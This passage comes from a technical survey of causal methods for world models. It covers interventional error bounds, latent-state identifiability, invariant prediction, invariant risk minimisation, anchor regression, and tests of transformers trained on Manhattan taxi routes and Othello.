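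where C is the largest value of q(a)/p(a). If p varies between situations, C is the largest ratio in any of them.

Suppose the held-out error is 0.01 and the people in the data took one of two actions 1% of the time. A test that uses both actions equally has C = 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the interventional error is at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A model reaches this bound if it is always right about the common action and always wrong about the rare one, because its held-out error is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and its interventional error is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another model with the same overall held-out error could make all its mistakes on the common action, and its interventional error would be only about 0.005.

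Measuring held-out error separately for each action does reveal the failure. Among 10,000 held-out records, about 100 contain the rare action, which is enough to show that the model is always wrong about it. Developers who publish only a single average lose this information. If an action never occurs, C is infinite and there are no records of that action to check. Under confounding, no finite C works, because the hospital model's held-out predictions have no error beyond unavoidable chance.

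*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves a version of the bound for whole sequences of actions, with error measured as log loss in excess of an ideal predictor's. The ratio then compares how often each complete history occurs under the plan and in the data. For the earlier ten-step plan, which the people in the data followed with probability 1/1,024, C is 1,024. Suwandi also shows that no smaller constant works for every pattern of errors, although a particular architecture might spread its errors more evenly.

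The bound still holds if a planner uses the model to choose its policy, but nothing then keeps C small. A planner looks for high predicted rewards, and it will tend to find them where the model is too optimistic, often in rarely visited situations. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in a plan's predicted reward by

δ + √((ln 2)·c·η/2),

where η is the excess log loss in bits, c is any threshold, and δ is the probability that the plan enters a branch more than c times as common under the plan as in the data. With η = 0.01 and c = 50, the square root is 0.42. This is a loose guarantee for a model that predicts its own kind of data almost perfectly.

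### Recovering a state "up to" a transformation

So far the variables have been given. A model that learns from video has only pixels and must work out its own variables, and different sets of variables can predict equally well. Yang, Wang and Huang (2026) explain why in *InfluenceField*. A model's correct latent state can be scrambled with any smooth, invertible function. If the model unscrambles the state before each prediction and scrambles the result again, every prediction about the observations stays the same.

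Exact recovery is therefore unrealistic, so theorists aim for recovery "up to" some class of transformations. Kori and Russo call a class of models identifiable up to an equivalence if any two models in it that imply the same data are equivalent. In their example, two models store a red and a blue block in opposite slots, which is harmless if everything else in the model is swapped to match. The table shows some common classes for a scene with a cup at position c and a knife at position k.

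| Recovered up to | Possible learned coordinates | Effect of changing one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and sign | k, −c | Moves one object |
| Relabelling and one-variable transformations | k³, eᶜ | Moves one object, on an unfamiliar scale |
| Rotation | (c + k)/√2, (c − k)/√2 | Moves both objects |
| Any invertible map | c + k³, k | May move both, by amounts that depend on their positions |

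Whether a rotation of the latent coordinates matters depends on what the intervention sets. A planner that chooses motor commands needs only the right prediction for each command, which rotated coordinates can provide. But someone who edits the latent state to find out what happens if the cup moves and the knife stays put needs a separate coordinate for each object.

### What LeJEPA recovers

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by using the representation of one observation to predict that of a related one, such as a later video frame, without reconstructing pixels. LeJEPA is a version that also pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so that the network cannot succeed by giving every observation the same representation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions,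 LeJEPA recovers the true latent state up to a rotation or reflection.

Their theorem assumes that the N true variables are independent and Gaussian, and that their distribution does not change over time. Between two views, each variable z becomes ρz plus independent Gaussian noise, with the same ρ for every variable. An unknown nonlinear process turns the variables into images. The training loss, which is the mean squared distance between the two representations, is then at least 2(1 − ρ)N and reaches this minimum only if the representation is a rotation or reflection of the true state.

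The proof splits each learned coordinate into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. Between the two views, a part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ. If ρ is 0.9, the linear part has correlation 0.9, the quadratic 0.81 and the cubic 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore lowers the correlation and raises the loss. A loss slightly above the minimum allows only a limited error in the recovered state. For example, when ρ is 0.9 and the representation has the required covariance, a loss 0.018 above the minimum means a mean squared error of at most 0.11.

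Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions and had up to 2,048 variables, a linear map from the representation accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance in the true state.

The next experiment trained the encoder on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, under two conditions. When the joint angles were drawn at random from a Gaussian, the share of variance explained (R²) reached 0.95. When the frames came from 10,000 episodes of an agent pursuing goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5, however far apart the paired frames were. The arm and the rendering were the same, so the difference came from the distribution of the data. It is unclear which feature of that distribution lowered R², because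 the goal-directed data violated several assumptions at once: the angles were not Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and angles wrapped around at the joint limits.

In planning, straight lines in the latent space of the encoder trained on random behaviour gave paths about as short as those planned with the true joint angles. The encoder trained on goal-directed behaviour gave longer paths. Yet most logs of experts and trained agents contain goal-directed behaviour.

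Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone cannot show whether the true variables are Gaussian. Inspecting the learned representation doesn't help, because training makes it Gaussian whether or not the true variables are. The theorem also doesn't cover how actions change the state, and the planning result assumes the planner already has the correct action-conditioned transitions.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the remaining rotation. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so no test on the distribution of the latent state can detect a rotation. But a rotation changes which pixels each coordinate affects. If the cup affects some pixels and the knife others, a coordinate that mixes the two affects both sets. DSReg searches for the rotation that minimizes the number of observed variables each coordinate affects, summed over coordinates.

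If no two true variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and their effects do not cancel in special ways, this recovers each variable up to relabelling and sign. A developer can sometimes judge from knowledge of the scene whether the first condition holds. For example, two lamps that both light the whole room would violate it. The effects of actions still have to be learned separately, from data in which the actions vary.

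### Learning the effects of actions

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add actions to the theory in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. In their setting, the next state is Az + Ba plus Gaussian noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are unknown matrices. They assume that the images contain the full state, that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, and that the noise is independent of both. This last assumption rules out hidden confounding, so exchangeability holds by assumption.

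Two further conditions are enough to recover the state and the average effect of every action, up to a common rotation or reflection. The first is that the least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than any nonlinear feature of the state. This holds for two variables whose predictable shares of variance are 0.8 and 0.7, because a quadratic feature of the first has a share of at most 0.8² = 0.64. With shares of 0.8 and 0.6, the theorem does not guarantee recovery, although errors in simulations changed smoothly across the boundary of this condition.

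The other condition is that actions vary in every direction even when the state is fixed. Suppose a driver always corrects half of the car's drift z, so that a = −0.5z. If the next position is z + a, the recorded next position is always 0.5z. The records would be the same if steering did nothing and the car drifted halfway back by itself.

A little random variation in the action is enough for identification in principle, but errors can still be large. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose error for more varied actions is 1/σ² times its error on the data. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 on the data becomes 1. This resembles the bound with C = 50, but here every action has positive probability density. The error for more varied actions can be this large because a wrong estimate of the action's effect adds little to the error on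 the data.

In their simulations, models trained with no random variation predicted the outcomes of recorded actions well but those of alternative actions badly. As the variation grew, the errors for alternative actions shrank, and a planner that used the model got much closer to its goals. A developer can estimate the amount of variation if the learned state is right. The assumptions of linear dynamics and a Gaussian state are harder to check, and the theorem covers only the average next state, not the probabilities of different outcomes.

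Actions can also help separate the variables. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that a JEPA-style model recovers each of d variables up to relabelling and one-variable transformations if at least 2d + 1 actions change the variables' dynamics in sufficiently different ways. The variables need not be Gaussian, but the images must determine the state, the noise must be independent of the state and action, and each variable must have its own noise. The raw observations do not directly show whether the actions change the hidden dynamics in sufficiently different ways.

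Their tests compare each learned coordinate with its best-matching true variable and average the correlations. In simulation, this score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as the researchers removed more of the observed coordinates, so that the observations no longer determined the state.

A model can recover the overall state well without separating its variables. In one visual environment, a nonlinear decoder reconstructed the true state from the representation of an earlier model, PLDM, with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's score for individual variables was 0.485. The representation contained almost all the information, but with the variables mixed together. Liu and colleagues also trained their own model on three kinds of robot and tested it on two others, where its predictions of the latent state kept an R² above 0.90 for 20 steps. These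 rollouts followed actions recorded on the new robots, so they are stronger evidence of transfer to new robots than of accuracy under actions the operators would not have chosen.

### Intervening on the latent variables

Interventional causal representation learning identifies the variables more directly, by changing them one at a time and observing the effects. Yang and colleagues study this approach for a model that divides an image into locations, each with its own block of latent variables. Each training example pairs an ordinary scene with the same scene after an edit at a known location, such as the removal of an object. A simulator carries out the edits.

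An edit sets the true variables at location i to a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The corresponding learned edit may change only block i of the representation. If the two edits always lead to the same prediction, and different edited states never lead to the same next state, then the other learned blocks cannot depend on the true variables at location i. Repeating this argument for every location shows that each learned block depends only on its own location. The model then has the correct graph of which locations influence which, although the scale and arrangement of the variables within each block remain unknown.

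The theorem needs only one edited value per location, but it needs that edit in combination with every possible state of the rest of the scene. No finite set of pairs satisfies this exactly, and outside a simulator even one exact pair is hard to obtain, because nobody can film the same moment with and without an object. The requirement that different states lead to different next states can also fail in ordinary physics, as when a ball released from either side of a bowl ends up at the bottom.

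In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) test whether a recovered state gives the right answers about interventions. They leave a video diffusion model unchanged and train a small network on top of it, using extra information such as time or control commands to separate the latent variables. In one test system, a simulated two-legged robot, the learned coordinates contained essentially all the information about the robot's state (R² of 1.000), but their average correlation with individual state variables was only 0.63.

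The researchers then took 100 simulated trajectories and, from the same starting state, either set a velocity command to a chosen value or left it at zero. They compared the difference between the two outcomes over the following second with the difference the model predicted. For a command to walk backwards, the model predicted the direction and general course of the response correctly but underestimated its size. It was more accurate for a sideways command. A model trained on the robot's true state followed the fast initial response more closely, which suggests that some of the error came from the learned representation. The test did not cover commands outside the range of the training data.

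## Methods that look for relations stable across environments

A developer who cannot randomise actions or record every confounder may still have data from several hospitals, laboratories or operators. Statisticians call each of these settings an environment. Something about the system differs between environments, but the developer need not know exactly what.

If nobody intervenes on Y itself, the equation relating Y to its direct causes stays the same in every environment. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give an example in which alcohol affects brain activity, which affects reaction time. Alcohol may affect people's brains differently while the effect of brain activity on reaction time stays the same. Other relations, such as the one between Y and its effects, often change between environments. Several methods therefore search for relations that hold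 in every environment, in the hope that these are the causal ones.

### A cause and an effect as predictors

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with three variables:

- X₁ = noise with variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ and X₂ each give an estimate of Y, with errors of variance s and 1. The best predictor weights each by its precision:

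Ŷ = X₁/(1 + s) + s·X₂/(1 + s).

The predictor that uses both variables has a mean squared error of s/(1 + s). When s = 1, both weights are 0.5 and the error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses X₁ alone, so the predictor with both variables would do better on a held-out test. But X₂ is an effect of Y, so setting X₂ does not change Y. Setting X₂ to 10 instead of 0 raises this predictor's estimate of Y by 5, and its mean squared error at X₂ = 10 is 26.25. The error of the predictor that uses X₁ alone is still 1.

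Data from a second environment with s = 4 show the problem. The best weights change to 0.2 and 0.8 there, whereas a regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. A developer who pools equal amounts of data from the two environments will miss this, because the pooled regression gives a single pair of weights, 0.29 and 0.71.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that Y is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, that the noise is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment, and that nobody intervened on Y. The procedure has three steps:

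1. List every subset of the recorded variables, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether a regression of Y on it has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in all environments. Reject the subset if the difference is significant at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

With probability at least 1 − α, all the reported variables are direct causes of Y. The set of true direct causes is one of the subsets on the list, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject it, it contains every reported variable, because the reported variables are those that belong to every subset not rejected.

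The procedure reports nothing in the example above, because a change in s also changes Y's own noise. Suppose instead that Y's noise always has variance 1, and that the second environment raises the variance of X₁, the noise variance of X₂, or both, from 1 to 4. With enough data, the tests give these results:

| Subset | Both change | Only X₁ changes | Only X₂'s noise changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Rejected | Rejected | Survives |
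| X₁ | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| X₂ | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | Rejected | Survives | Rejected |
| Reported | X₁ | X₁ | Nothing |

When only X₁ changes, the subset containing both X₁ and X₂ survives, with a weight of 0.5 on each, and predicts Y better than X₁ alone. A developer who chose the most accurate stable predictor would therefore be wrong about the effect of setting X₂. The procedure avoids this mistake by reporting only the variables that all surviving subsets share. When only X₂'s noise changes, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set survives and the procedure finds no causes.

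*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If the environments meet certain conditions, the direct causes are the unique minimal invariant set, though not the only invariant set. The case in the last column of the table violates those conditions, since the empty set is smaller and also invariant. In simulations with eight variables and 1,000 samples, larger sets that contained the direct causes passed the test, as the theory predicts.

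With data from a single environment, the procedure never rejects the empty set of predictors, so it makes no causal claims. Researchers can sometimes split such data into environments using a variable that Y cannot influence. Peters and colleagues split records of American school pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college. The procedure did not reject 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of attributes. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had a clear effect on whether the pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes the method as conservative when the environments disturb too few of the relevant mechanisms.

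In 100 simulated settings, invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while every rival method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. Keeping that rate low meant missing some causes. Invariant causal prediction was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

Peters and colleagues also tested the method against real interventions, using measurements of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To check a claim that one gene affected another, they withheld the strain lacking the first gene and counted the claim as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain fell in the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. Six of the method's eight claims that they could check were correct. Guessing would be right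 9.2% of the time, and only one or two of each rival method's eight strongest claims were correct.

This is direct evidence of interventional validity, although eight claims are very few for so many genes. The results also depended on a rule that discarded genes for which no model fitted well. With a looser version of the rule, the method made 21 claims, and nine were correct.

### What happens with a hidden confounder

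The basic method assumes that no hidden confounder affects Y. The hospital example shows what can happen when one does. Suppose a second hospital treats 70% of severe and 30% of mild cases, and neither hospital records severity. Among treated patients, 54% recover in the first hospital and 62% in the second. Among untreated patients, the rates are 75% and 65%. The relation between treatment and recovery differs between the hospitals, so the procedure rejects it and returns no answer. This is better than using the first hospital's data alone, which wrongly suggested that treatment does harm.

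The protection can fail if two changes cancel out. Suppose that 66% of the second hospital's patients are severe cases, and that its doctors treat about 95% of severe and 21% of mild cases. Both hospitals then have the same recovery rates, 54% with treatment and 75% without it, although their overall recovery rates differ. The procedure correctly identifies treatment as a cause of recovery but gives the effect the wrong sign. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence, and data from a third hospital would probably reveal the error.

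### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset is impractical with many variables, and it makes little sense for images, where no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn a representation Φ of the input. They look for one that predicts well and for which the same classifier w is optimal in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in each environment e,

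where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. They call this invariant risk minimisation. Because the problem is hard to solve directly, they replace the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a number that scales its output. If a predictor has the best scale in some environment, a small change in w does not lower the error there, and the penalty is zero. The pooled predictor from the earlier example, with weights of 0.29 and 0.71, is penalized because its best scale is 0.85 when s = 1 and 1.05 when s = 4. For X₁ alone, the best scale is 1 in both environments, so the penalty is zero. Unlike invariant causal prediction, the method allows Y's own noise to change between environments, because these changes do not affect the best prediction from Y's causes.

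Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
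|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network would be much more accurate on held-out data from the training environments. The test environment intervenes on colour by changing how it depends on the label, so high accuracy in that environment is some evidence that a network answers correctly when someone recolours a digit.

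### Anchor regression

The causal relation is not always the best one for prediction in a new environment. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise between the two aims. An anchor is a variable that influences the system but that nothing in the system influences, such as the laboratory that ran an experiment. Anchor regression splits the prediction errors into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder, and minimises

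(mean squared remainder) + γ·(mean squared part explained by the anchor).

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that vary systematically with the anchor.

In one of their examples, the anchor A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and H is a hidden confounder:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. Suppose that in a new environment X = t + H + noise, where t is a fixed shift. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors for different values of t.

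| Predictor | Slope | t = 1 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the worst error over all shifts up to a size that depends on γ. In this example, setting γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal slope is best only when shifts can be very large.

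At small shifts, a slope above 1 predicts Y better than the causal slope because X still depends partly on H. A high X is evidence of a high H, which also raises Y. If somebody sets X to a value x, X no longer gives any information about H. The mean squared error of a predictor with slope b is then (1 − b)²x² + 5, which the causal slope, b = 1, minimizes for every x. For t = 1.8, the most accurate predictor in the table overstates by 29% the effect of setting X.

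Anchor regression reaches the causal slope here because the anchor affects Y only through X and is independent of H. If the anchor also acts directly on Y or H, the method can still give robust predictions, but its coefficients are not guaranteed to be causal, however large γ is. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a two-environment example in which anchor regression, with the environment label as the anchor, does not converge to the causal coefficients.

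### The number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study how many environments invariant risk minimisation needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for dₑ environmental features. If everything is linear and there is unlimited data from each of E environments, the method finds the best invariant predictor when E is greater than dₑ. If E is dₑ or less, its optimum relies on environmental features.

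A combination of environmental features can appear invariant if its relation to the label happens to match in all the training environments. With E environments and dₑ environmental features, this places E conditions on dₑ weights, and the conditions can generally be met if E is at most dₑ. The resulting predictor also has a lower training error than the truly invariant one, so the method selects it. Colored MNIST has one environmental feature, colour, and two training environments. If the backgrounds of photographs varied in 100 independent ways, the theorem would require 101 environments.

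For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained one elsewhere. In training, the share of inputs on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially as dₑ grows. In a sufficiently different environment where the environmental correlations reverse, it can be wrong about 97% of the time.

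This construction proves that a bad solution can score almost perfectly, but not that training would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments, and they described their theorem on the number of environments as pessimistic. But that theorem covers only linear representations, and they could not prove a nonlinear version. Later work, such as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), has tried to extend the approach to nonlinear models.

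Invariant risk minimisation and five other newer methods still generally need sufficiently varied interventions to guarantee that they recover the causes, according to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictors from Multi-environment Data* (2026). A developer with data from only three hospitals or four robots may not have enough variation.

### Accuracy in new domains

Machine-learning researchers have mostly judged these methods by their accuracy in domains absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new style of picture. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, using three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results across all the datasets.

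They also argued that such an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In Colored MNIST, ordinary training scores 87% in the training environments and invariant risk minimisation scores 71%, so a developer who chose the penalty weight λ by held-out accuracy in those environments would set λ to zero.

One response has been to measure and select models differently. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a method with only competitive average accuracy but higher worst-domain accuracy than every baseline it was compared with. It also found that selecting models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than selecting them by validation accuracy. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods still performed about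 the same as ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts between real domains, although its own method did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, and selected the features that influence the outcome. In every task, models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained only on the causal features, both in the original domain and in new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Specialised causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

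In reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several of the supposedly causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features had a stable one. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation failed in these datasets, but not whether causal predictors generalise better when the assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a developer relying on it would have to know in advance whether the assumptions hold.

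The two-predictor example shows why using all the features often gives more accurate predictions. Suppose a developer trains on data with s = 1, and in a new domain only the noise variance of X₂ changes, to v. The predictor with both variables then has an error of (1 + v)/4. The causal predictor, which uses X₁ alone, is more accurate only if v exceeds 3, three times its value in training. But the predictor with both variables gives the wrong answer about the effect of setting X₂ for every value of v.

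Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant predictors often do worse than other predictors on realistic benchmarks. The training domains usually do not determine which features are invariant, and invariant features may predict weakly in the new domain. They study linear regression with plentiful data from an old domain, a few labelled examples from the new one, and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. If the best set's error is lower than the others' by Δ, choosing it reliably takes a number of new examples proportional to 1/Δ, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Large shifts tend to make Δ larger, so causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ greatly.

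In one of their examples, a symptom of skin cancer has the same relation to the disease in two populations. The symptom helps predict the disease in both, and a model that left it out would be less accurate, but removing the symptom would not cure the disease. Models that use such a symptom score higher on benchmarks like those above, which do not test what a model predicts if a doctor treats the symptom alone. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence against invariance methods as a general way to achieve accuracy in new domains, but weak evidence about which models answer interventional questions correctly.

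### Learning how a system changes

To apply these methods to a world model, one can take Y to be a variable in the next state, or the rate of change of that variable, and treat the current state and action as its possible causes. The order of events then rules out the mistake in the two-predictor example, since an effect of the next state cannot be part of the current one. Hidden common causes remain a problem, as when a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall before a storm that the barometer did not cause.

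Operators with different habits can serve as environments. In the earlier steering example, a driver always corrected half of the car's drift z, so the next position was 0.5z, and the log could not show whether steering had any effect. Suppose a second driver always corrects a quarter of the drift, and the next position is then 0.75z. If the same linear equation, next position = pz + qa, holds for both drivers, then

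- p − 0.5q = 0.5
- p − 0.25q = 0.75

and the only solution is p = q = 1. Two drivers who never act at random are enough to reveal the full effect of steering.

Ordinary regression on the pooled logs would give the same answer here, but comparing environments can also reveal that the logs omit something relevant. Suppose a third driver corrects a tenth of the drift and also feels gusts of wind, which the log omits, and steers to cancel each one exactly. The next position is then always 0.9z, whatever the recorded steering, so steering appears to have no effect in this driver's log, which conflicts with the other two. If all three drivers had corrected a tenth of the drift and cancelled the gusts, their logs would have agreed, and steering would have wrongly appeared to have no effect.

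Researchers have adapted the idea to scientific and reinforcement-learning models. The penalty in anchor regression does not apply to systems described by differential equations, such as chemical reactions, because the quantity to predict is a rate of change, which researchers must approximate from measurements. For these systems, Rothenhäusler and colleagues cite a method by Pfister, Bauer and Peters that similarly trades off predictive accuracy against stability across experimental conditions and learns models that generalise better to unseen experiments. In reinforcement learning, researchers have applied invariant prediction to block Markov decision processes, in which each observation, such as an image, comes from exactly one hidden state. The environments may share hidden dynamics but differ in irrelevant details, such as the background of the images, which the learned state should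 leave out.

All of these uses require the environments to share the equation for the next state. Changing the operator, task or scenery may leave the equation unchanged, but changing the machine often alters it. A heavier car responds differently to the same steering, so comparing logs from light and heavy cars may reveal no stable relation unless the logs also record the weight.

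## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

Checking a model's prediction about an action nobody took usually requires someone to take that action. In a board game or on a street map, the rules give the answer for every possible move, so several groups have trained neural networks on records from such worlds and compared their predictions with the rules. The earlier moves also fully determine which moves are legal next, so a hidden confounder cannot distort the predictions of a network that sees all the earlier moves. If the network still fails when someone changes a move, the cause must be gaps in the training data or what the network learned from that data.

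### Detours in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route lists a starting point, a destination and then every turn as a compass direction, and the transformer learns to predict the next turn. The true world is a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The start and end points came from real taxi rides. The researchers generated the routes between them in three ways: as shortest paths, as "noisy" shortest paths that imitate traffic by randomly changing street lengths, and as random walks.

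On held-out trips, almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at these results would have little reason to doubt the network.

The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there. Each detour is an intervention on the turn. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn.

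The shortest-path training routes have about 38 turns on average. If the test routes were similar, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them. Since 31% of the routes failed, a single detour was probably enough to make a route fail in most cases.

The comparison between the random-walk and shortest-path networks is not entirely fair, because the random-walk network was much larger and learned from 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path network. But the network trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the random-walk network and learned from 31 million routes, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-path network. The variety of turns therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of routes.

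### Compression and distinction

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead:

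- **Compression.** Take two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Whatever is legal after one is legal after the other. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one route, and check that it gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route as well. A single violation means that the pair fails.
- **Distinction.** Take routes that lead to two different situations, and find the shortest continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also accepts in one situation and rejects in the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's own predictions that are real.

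They applied the same tests to two networks that play Othello, a board game played on an eight-by-eight grid. One was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The table shows the results, with the share of valid routes or games at different detour rates.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
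| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The five networks perform almost identically without detours, but at a detour rate of 10%, two are nearly perfect and three are nearly useless. The three that failed had learned from moves or routes that people or algorithms chose to reach a goal. Championship players avoid bad moves, and shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so the data rarely show what happens after a mistake.

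### Why the random-walk network gets lost

Even the random-walk network scored only 0.50 on compression. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map, though later work has qualified this conclusion.

Part of the problem was too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, made six passes through the random-walk data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With ordinary training, 85% of routes were then valid at a detour rate of 75%, and the compression score was 0.65. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 95% and 0.71. All their networks scored 100% on legal next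 turns, so that test could not distinguish the training methods.

Their results also suggest that compression is an imperfect guide to how well a network handles detours. Training to predict several future turns jointly gave a compression score of only 0.32, but 87% of routes with detours were valid, slightly more than with ordinary training.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the original random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. The representations of the intersections also contained the correct set of legal turns in 99.4% of cases. Editing the internal position usually changed the next turn accordingly, so the network uses this information.

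The network fails because it sometimes misidentifies its current position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current position is weak, another intersection's pattern can become stronger. Often this causes no error, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. But if the wrong intersection has different legal turns, the network may predict a turn onto a street that does not exist.

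The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This describes 0.1% of situations in ordinary data but 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. Detours also cause such situations by repeatedly pushing the taxi away from its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that individual forced turns disturbed the network's internal state no more than other turns did.

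They also question what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had the right position after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during long and unusual continuations. When they moved the destination further away without changing the initial routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

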